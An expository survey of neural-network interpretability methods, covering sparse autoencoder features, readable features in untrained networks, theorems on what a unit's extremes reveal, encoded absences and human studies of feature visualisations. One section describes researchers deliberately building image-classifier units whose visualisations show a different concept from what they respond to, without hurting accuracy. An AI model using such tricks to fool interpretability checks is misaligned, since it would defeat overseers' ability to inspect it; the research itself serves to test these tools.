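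A method called stitching moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature carries information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the two autoencoders were already representing the same thing. In practice, the researchers sorted features by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller autoencoder, which predicted the effect fairly well. Of the 1,536 features in the larger autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one, so the smaller set was incomplete. One of those 657 activates on the phrase "make sure".

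The larger sets had a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could use six features, with two active for a blue square, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The top-activating examples would look coherent either way, as a set of blue things or a set of blue squares, so their coherence would not show which features the network uses.

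To look for features in GPT-2 that combine smaller ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the larger features are not simply sums of them. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that features can be interpretable without being unique.

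Nobody can check the features found in an ordinary network against a correct answer. The Sparse Transformer makes this check possible because the output of each feed-forward layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's outputs, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit on how many can be active. They then found the feature direction most similar to each neuron's vector. The average similarity was only 0.465, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, although the autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error was below 4 per cent.

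A transcoder, which is trained to predict the layer's outputs from its inputs, averaged 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it does better because it must reproduce the layer's calculation, whereas the autoencoder can use a convenient description of the results. Their model is small but close to an ideal case for a sparse autoencoder, and even there the autoencoder achieved a good reconstruction without recovering the units that the layer computes with.

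### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether readable features require a trained network at all. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at the very start of training, with its original random weights;
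- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original input and output embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors;
- a control in which the trained weights stayed but fresh random noise replaced the vector for each token, so that even repeated words had nothing in common.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

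For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The control stayed near 0.5, which shows that the procedure can give low scores when there is no pattern to describe. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text and when they varied the number of features.

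A random network can have readable features because each token still enters it as a consistent vector. If the activations are a sum of a few directions, they can be written as h = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with ReLUs also preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

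In the twelfth layer of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature activated on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its top examples were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The feature's description began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which fits only the tennis example.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that activates on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, where features that activated on many different tokens usually had poor descriptions. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and good descriptions, so training had produced more complex features that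 the average score did not reveal. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks.

A description of a feature in an untrained network can be accurate about what activates the feature, even though no training has adapted the later layers to use it and the network's predictions are very poor. Being able to describe a unit clearly therefore does not show that training has matched what activates the unit to how later layers use it. A high readability score for a trained network is much more informative if the researchers also report the score for the same network with random weights.

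### What a high score leaves untested

The Sparse Transformer is designed to have readable neurons from the start. Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 of its neurons and compared them with neurons from dense models, which don't limit how many neurons can be active. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top-activating examples, then used the description to try to tell ten new examples that activated the neuron from ten that did not.

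| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Smallest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Guessing | – | 0.5 | – |

Comparing 0.866 with 0.565 exaggerates the benefit of sparsity, because the smallest dense model also has far fewer neurons. The dense model of the same width is a better comparison, and the gap of about 0.2 is still large. Limiting how many neurons are active evidently makes them easier to describe.

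However, the active examples in the test were more likely to be strong than weak, so a description could miss much of a neuron's weaker activity and still score well. The comparison also lacks an untrained Sparse Transformer. Random networks can produce features that follow single words, so an untrained model might score well above 0.5. Only the difference between the trained and untrained models' scores would then reflect what training had added.

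The score also doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic descriptions in general have this limit. Korznikov and colleagues tested that effect separately by switching off small groups of neurons and observing the output.

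## What the strongest response leaves out

Take two units that each receive a single input x between 0 and 1, with these activations:

f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both activations are 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, so the units have the same preferred input, the same least preferred input and the same activations at both. In between they have little in common:

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
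| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit's activation is a function of its input, and a preferred input is only one point on that function. The activation f exceeds half its maximum only when x is above about 0.93, while g does so whenever x is above about 0.07. Someone who saw only the extremes might describe both units as detectors of high x, although g responds strongly to almost every input.

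### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They reasoned that if a feature visualisation helps people understand a unit, it should help them predict how the unit will respond to a new input. In their set-up, a unit is a function f whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and whose activation also lies between 0 and 1. The researcher receives

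Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, followed by those two activations. This is more than a real search provides, since gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum and usually looks only for a maximum. A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of the whole function, whether it is a formula or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation over all inputs.

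A simple decoder predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every input. Its error is at most (f_max − f_min)/2, because no activation lies further from the midpoint than that (Proposition 1 of the paper). This decoder does not use the two inputs, so a useful visualisation should allow a smaller error.

Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of one. For every decoder and every unit, there is a unit with the same four items on which the decoder's error is at least half the range. The proof uses two ramps, which can be built from ReLUs:

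r(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

s(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The activation r stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1. The activation s rises to 1 by the time x reaches 0.5 and stays there. Since they have the same extremes, a decoder given only those extremes must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, r is 0 and s is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

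Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the decoder only has to classify a new input's activation as nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Again, for any decoder and any unit that is not constant, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the decoder gets at least one input wrong. For example, the ramps r and s lie on opposite sides of the halfway mark for every x between 0.25 and 0.75.

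Geirhos and colleagues worked out what the extremes guarantee when the researcher already knows something about the unit:

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Predict any activation, exactly or approximately? | Tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Training minimised the network's average error | No | No |
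| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never rises above a line joining two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
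| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row about slopes shows how strong the extra knowledge has to be. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, it must equal x. A limit of 2 allows both r and s. A network can label a barely altered picture of a school bus "ostrich", which suggests that image classifiers can have very steep slopes. Convexity might let a decoder bring the error below half the range, but it cannot guarantee an error below a quarter of it.

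A decoder can fail even when a unit computes only a weighted sum of two inputs. If each input must be between 0 and 1, the activations 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they are 0.9 and 0.1. If the search instead allowed negative inputs and limited their total size, it would return inputs proportional to each unit's weights, and these would be quite different for the two units.

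### From worst cases to trained units

Even where the table has a "no", some decoder happens to predict any given unit perfectly. The theorems show that a decoder that succeeds on one unit fails on some other unit with the same extremes. They do not show that training ever produces that other unit, or that the decoder fails on many inputs rather than one.

The row about trained networks doesn't close this gap, because the proof chooses training data to suit the counterexample. A researcher who knows that a network was trained on ImageNet knows more than the proof takes into account. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions and that many similar functions would also work, so a network could plausibly learn them in training. They leave how often this happens as an open problem, and the answer may depend on the data.

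Geirhos and colleagues discuss an experiment on trained units by Borowski and colleagues (2021). People saw images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation, then chose which of two photographs activated the unit strongly. They did better than chance. However, one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the experiment did not test the middle of the range, where f and g differ most. Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict with Theorem 2, since people's expectations may be right for the units in the experiment and wrong for others. The two results are logically compatible, but consistent success on randomly chosen units would still suggest that misleading units are uncommon.

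The results apply to top-activating examples as well as synthetic images. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and differ close to them, so these examples give no guarantee either. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its feature visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. In experiments, they examined the separate question of whether a network processes synthetic images and photographs in similar ways.

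A preferred input still shows something the unit responds to strongly. The theorems are about inferring the rest of the function from that response. To learn the rest, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the unit's activations on a wide sample of ordinary inputs.

### Units that respond to something missing

The maximum can leave out a part of the input on which a unit depends. Let x₁ measure the amount of fur in an image and x₂ the amount of grass, both from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

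z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

Any input with x₁ = 1 maximises z₁, but a search that penalises input size ends at (1, 0), as it does for z₂. Both preferred inputs contain fur and no grass, although grass has no effect on z₁. Adding grass to give (1, 1) leaves z₁ at 1 but lowers z₂ to 0.

*What is Missing?* calls this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation:

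a(input with the concept) < a(input without it)

A network can build such a unit by giving it a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, as with grass in z₂. The unit also needs a source of positive activation, so that it is active when the concept is missing. Fur provides this for z₂, but a positive bias or an average over the previous layer would also work.

The researchers first tried the idea on a motion detector modelled on a circuit in the fruit fly, with weights they set by hand. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and another averages the two. The example that most activated the subtracting output contained only left-to-right motion. The least activating example contained right-to-left motion, which the output subtracts.

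They also trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The "no green pixel" output learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The patches that activated this output most contained red and blue pixels, which were equally common in both categories, and nothing in them indicated that green mattered. Top-activating patches can therefore mislead people about an output too, though here people can see from the label what is missing.

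For a more realistic test, the researchers used three ImageNet classifiers: VGG19 and ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They took each unit in the last layer before the classification step and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all the units:

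| Model | No patch | Random patch | One of the unit's most activating patches | One of the unit's least activating patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches reduced activation more than random patches did in all three models, and the difference was large in the two convolutional networks. It was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last blocks of layers but much weaker in the middle ones.

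These counts are less striking than they sound. Any reduction in activation satisfies the definition, and most units with some negative incoming weights will have an input that lowers their activation. The researchers also chose the patches for their low activations. In the convolutional networks, the measured activation is an average over the image, so a patch with a very low activation lowers the average even if it does not change the unit's response to the rest of the image.

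The effect on ResNet-50's predictions is better evidence that absences matter to a network. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the channel that contributed most to the prediction and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed for 84 per cent of images, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2 and 3.5 per cent. The remaining effect is modest and may be an underestimate, because the researchers chose the patches using a single channel.

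In some channels, the absent concept came from a closely related category. In one example, features of a Border collie activate the channel, and features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog, inhibit it. The researchers selected the patches for these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate a possible use of absences but don't show how common it is.

A model that seems to be repaired can still have a fault if the repair overlooks what the model infers from a feature's absence. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a coloured patch. During training, they also taught it not to treat the patch as evidence for "benign". When they tested it on pictures with the patches next to the malignant lesions instead, it recognised only 17 per cent of those lesions, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.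 When they also trained it not to treat the patch as evidence against "malignant", the figure rose to 43 per cent.

*What is Missing?* recommends searching for the input that minimises a hidden unit's activation as well as the one that maximises it. With the same size penalty, the minimising search ends at (0, 0) for z₁ and at (0, 1) for z₂, so the grass appears. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, because afterwards z₂ is zero for every image with at least as much grass as fur. However, minimisation adds only one more point on the function. The units f and g have the same minimum and maximum, and the theorems already give the decoder both.

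### Several kinds of preferred input

A unit's activation can also have several separate peaks. Searches from different random images often miss this because they end at similar pictures. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) therefore made their starting images from training images. For each output of CaffeNet, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training images in its category into ten groups according to how the network represented them. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and started a search from each average.

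For the "grocery store" output, the searches produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from a car park. The network's top labels for two of these pictures were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images that activated it most. The resulting pictures did not differ noticeably in the first two layers. From the third layer on, they began to differ slightly in rotation and pose, and in higher layers they differed in the number and type of objects. A picture for one sixth-layer unit looked like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated the unit most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might be a "something underwater" unit.

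The researchers could not tell whether the unit really responds to this mixture or whether their groups had failed to separate several distinct preferences. Two other methods, which trace a response back to the pixels responsible, did not settle the question. The grocery store output's label connects apples to shopfronts, but the connection between turtles and divers is the researchers' own interpretation.

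The method cannot show how many kinds of preferred input a unit has, because the researchers set the number of groups themselves. They also picked the published examples of hidden units by hand. But the starting image does not fully determine the result. For one hidden unit, searches that began from images of a photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog.

### Top examples that change with the dataset

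Real examples can hide a unit's other preferences because a dataset contains only some of the inputs that the unit could receive. Suppose a neuron in a language model has the activation u + v, where u measures sports vocabulary and v measures dates. Its top examples would have only sport in common in a collection of match reports without dates, and only dates in common in a collection of historical records. Each set looks coherent, but a label based on one would not describe the other.

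Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found a problem of this kind in BERT, an early language model, and called it an interpretability illusion. The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron seemed to express a single simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated. Directions in BERT's activation space produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead of neurons would not automatically solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of that space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common datasets, and they recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

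*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the illusion may not affect some findings. First, the paper studies neurons that predict a particular next token, which are likely to behave more consistently across contexts than neurons in general. Second, the examples come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of examples draws on at least two of them. Two datasets are not many, though, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one type of text. The first reason also depends on knowing which token a neuron promotes, which top-activating examples alone do not show.

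### Different concepts at different strengths

Even with a broad dataset, the highest activations may not represent a unit's usual behaviour. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations in several language models on texts labelled by category, such as business or sport news. Each neuron's activations within a category formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a category, the distributions for different categories had different averages and often overlapped little.

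One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B mainly responded to science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation distribution were about microchips and processors. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as a story about Wi-Fi subscription plans. Those near the lower end included themes from sport and world news. If these few examples are typical, the neuron's top-activating texts would suggest a stronger link to business than it usually has.

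Haider and colleagues tested the idea by ablation. For each neuron and category, they defined a range from the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

This covers nearly 99 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution. They then compared setting the neuron to zero on every text with setting it to zero only when its activation fell inside the range. If the ranges for all categories coincided, both procedures would do about the same damage to the other categories. The researchers ablated 30 per cent of the neurons in a late layer of Llama, and 50 per cent in BERT and GPT-2. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on encyclopaedia articles in 14 categories:

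| Model | Target category, whole neuron | Target category, range only | Other categories, whole neuron | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, the range was enough to remove most of the target category while leaving the others nearly intact, so the ranges were well separated. In Llama, they were only partly separated, since the other categories still lost 66 points. BERT's accuracy hardly changed under either procedure, so its results provide little evidence about the ranges.

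Categories also overlapped more in neurons that were less strongly associated with a category, and in GPT-2's early layers. Distinct ranges began to appear around the fifth or sixth layer. Even where the ranges are separate, the network may not use them as separate signals. The next layer multiplies a neuron's activation by the same weight whatever the activation's size, so it needs other neurons or a nonlinear step to respond specifically to a middle range.

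## Whether synthetic images explain responses to ordinary ones

A synthetic image can excite a unit strongly without showing why ordinary photographs excite it. Suppose a unit has the activation

a = n + 4s

where n measures fur and s measures a fine checkerboard pattern that never occurs in photographs. If the search subtracts half the sum of the squares, it ends at n = 1 and s = 4, where the activation is 17. The resulting picture is mostly checkerboard, and checkerboards really do excite the unit. But s is zero in every photograph, so only fur can explain why the unit is more active on one photograph than on another.

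The search establishes that the image it produces excites the unit, but showing that the image also explains the unit's responses to photographs requires separate evidence. Researchers have looked for this evidence by comparing activations inside networks and by asking people to make predictions from the images.

### A unit built to mislead

Besides proving how little a unit's extremes guarantee, Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that behaves one way on photographs and another way during the search. They started with two outputs of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. One responds to feathers, with activation h, and the other to doughnuts, with activation d. They then trained a separate classifier whose output e is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation, including the noise it starts from. In simplified form, the new unit computes

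a = ReLU(d − ke) + ReLU(h − k(1 − e))

where k is a large number, such as 100. Take a photograph of a feather with h = 8 and d = 3. Since e is 1, the first term is ReLU(−97), which is 0, and the second is 8. During the search e is 0, so the second term vanishes and the unit's activation is simply d. The search therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs and ignores doughnuts.

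When the researchers gave every output a misleading picture in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also found a method that needs no classifier and tried it on ResNet-50. Synthetic images cause unusually high activations, so the researchers added units that stay at zero throughout the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical feature visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

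These experiments prove that a unit's feature visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. But someone has to build such units deliberately, and nothing in the experiments suggests that training produces them.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered Inception-V1 processes synthetic images and photographs similarly on the way to the same output. The synthetic images were feature visualisations of the network's last-layer units. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows why photographs of cats raise the cat score, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

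For each layer, they compared the activations for two images with Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the units from least to most active for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for photographs paired with the synthetic image for their class. They then put the results on a common scale:

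score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means the synthetic image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another. A score of 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs from other classes are. For example, if the average correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the synthetic image and photographs of its class, the score is 0.1.

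The average score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the synthetic cat than to photographs of flowers or pizzas. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which goes further than the test supports. A picture can differ from a photograph in colour and fine texture and still show the right object, as a line drawing does, so low scores in the early layers may be harmless. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but reply that scores are also low in layers that other researchers have described as responding to parts of objects. Even a good picture can be expected to score below 1, because photographs of goldfish also share water and glass, which a picture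 of the fish alone would lack. But the missing background does not easily explain scores near 0.

The rise in the last third is weak evidence for the pictures. The search maximises a last-layer unit, so some similarity near that unit is likely even if the activity reached it by a different path. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point, and describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

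The researchers chose output units because the correct class is known, and they tested only one network and one way of making the pictures. The search for the preferred input of a unit in a middle layer has a different target, and the resulting picture might match that unit's top photographs better or worse than the output units' pictures did. They recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

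### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

If a picture explains a unit's responses to photographs, people who see it should be able to predict some of those responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this for hidden channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People chose which of two new photographs activated a unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. In the main version, they first saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, which were either all synthetic or all photographs.

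In the first experiment, ten participants were right on 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. In a second small experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was lower with synthetic references, at 72 per cent, but almost the same with photographs, at 91 per cent.

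In the first experiment, channels that the researchers had picked for their readable synthetic images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with convolutional networks, so the images were not simply too technical for beginners.

Synthetic images evidently contain some information about how a unit responds to photographs, even if they pass through the early layers differently. But some of the participants' success may have come from elimination. If all the weakly activating images show maize, a participant can reject the new photograph of maize without knowing what excites the unit.

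*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two other networks. It replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about what excites the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An earlier study had found ResNet-50 easier to interpret, with a score of 83 per cent against 80 for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, ViT-B/32 does better, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

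Elimination cannot explain all of the success with synthetic images. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed participants one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Participants still scored about 65 per cent with a synthetic image, compared with 73 per cent with a photograph.

The comparison may seem unfair to synthetic images because photographs look more like the new photographs than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain responses to natural inputs, which is a good answer if the aim is prediction. But because of this resemblance, participants can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to dogs, and its top photographs all show dogs with tennis balls, a participant who thinks it responds to tennis balls will still choose correctly whenever the new photograph contains both.

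### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Synthetic images are supposed to be good at separating the dog from the ball. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knew that the unit responds to dogs would choose the copy where the dog was still visible.

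Fifty online participants worked in each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic references, and another saw nine top-activating photographs. A third saw a mixture, and a fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The last group saw no references. The table shows the average accuracy beside the results from the earlier task:

| Experiment | No references | Synthetic | Photographs |
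|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants | – | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered images | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Mixed and blurred references gave almost the same accuracy as the synthetic ones. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but only by about seven percentage points. Two simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well, each with 63 per cent accuracy: choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, and choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area.

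Carelessness does not seem to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers completed the whole task themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The task was also limited, because a square of fixed size may hide several things at once or only part of the important one. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so some trials were hard because there was little difference to predict. But participants who were shown photographs faced the same difficulties and did equally well, so the experiment gives no sign that synthetic images are better than photographs at showing which part of an image matters.

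### Other networks and less extreme photographs

To check whether these results were specific to Inception-V1, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two new photographs across nine networks, including larger and newer ones. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Top-activating photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network where they compared the two.

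One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Researchers had expected such training to give better feature visualisations, because it leaves fewer ways to excite a unit with static. The synthetic images for this network helped people significantly more than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, but its photographs were still far more helpful. Reducing the ways static can excite a unit may therefore improve synthetic images without making them as helpful as photographs.

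The new photographs in this task had come from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance. It also fell sharply with photographic references, so the problem is not limited to synthetic images.

A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than 99 in every 100 photographs do. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak, with no separate group of extreme photographs. If there had been a separate group with its own cause, the references would have illustrated something different from the new photographs, which was the most obvious reason for attributing the drop to an unfair task. The smooth taper removes that reason, though it doesn't prove that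 one cause operates throughout, because two causes can produce overlapping activations.

Colin and colleagues used a different task to study sparse autoencoder features in six current vision transformers. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a single new photograph, so they could not answer by eliminating a second one. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a transformer trained with labels.

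People can often locate a feature in a new photograph, but the experiment cannot show how much the synthetic image helped, because participants always saw it with the photographs and maps. In a companion task, participants described features in words and were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest location score, so their confidence that they understood a feature was a poor guide to how well they could locate it.

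### Judging explanations over the whole range

All these tests start from a unit's extremes, and most of them also end there. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* is about written explanations rather than pictures, but its method could apply to both. In this study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that human raters usually check an explanation only against the inputs that activate a neuron most. They instead measure the correlation between the neuron's activation a and the presence of the described concept c across all the images in a dataset:

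ρ = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on all 10 spaniels in a set of 100 images and 0 on everything else. The set also contains 30 other dogs. The explanation "dog" fits all the top images perfectly, but its correlation with the activation is only about 0.41, because the neuron ignores most dogs. The explanation "spaniel" has a correlation of 1.

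Checking one explanation against every image in a large dataset would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this by using a cheap image-and-text model to guess which images show the concept, sampling more of the images likely to affect the result, and correcting the average for the uneven sampling. This needed about a thirtieth as many labels as a uniform sample.

Rater errors are a further problem when a concept is rare. Raters in the pilot were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If only one image in 100 contains the concept, that error rate produces about 13 false sightings for each real one. The researchers therefore combined several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present.

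Researchers could test a synthetic image in a similar way by asking people whether each photograph in a broad sample contains what the image shows, then correlating their answers with the unit's activations. An image of checkerboard static would do badly on this test however strongly it excited the unit. An image of a dog would also do badly if the unit responded only to spaniels.

### What newer constraints change

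Photographs are usually more helpful than synthetic images, so some methods try to make synthetic images more like photographs. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in natural images and lets the search change only how the patterns line up. This prevents the search from filling the picture with unusually strong fine static. VITAL, which Gorgun and colleagues proposed in 2025, guides the search with statistics of the activations that real images produce inside the network. It also accounts for which activity is relevant to the target.

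VITAL's constraint is directly relevant to the low scores that Geirhos and colleagues found, because it pushes the picture's internal activations towards those of photographs. For the same reason, a better score would partly reflect the constraint itself, and researchers would still need to test whether the pictures helped people make better predictions.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, classes both methods as activation maximisation with a regulariser, the general name for a penalty or constraint like R. It also derives what any such penalty assumes. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is the unit's activation, is the same as finding the peak of

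exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as a prior, which describes how likely each image is before the unit is considered. If R is half the sum of the squared pixels and λ is 1, this factor is a bell curve centred on the all-zero image. A researcher who adds this penalty is in effect assuming that images follow that curve, but photographs do not follow it.

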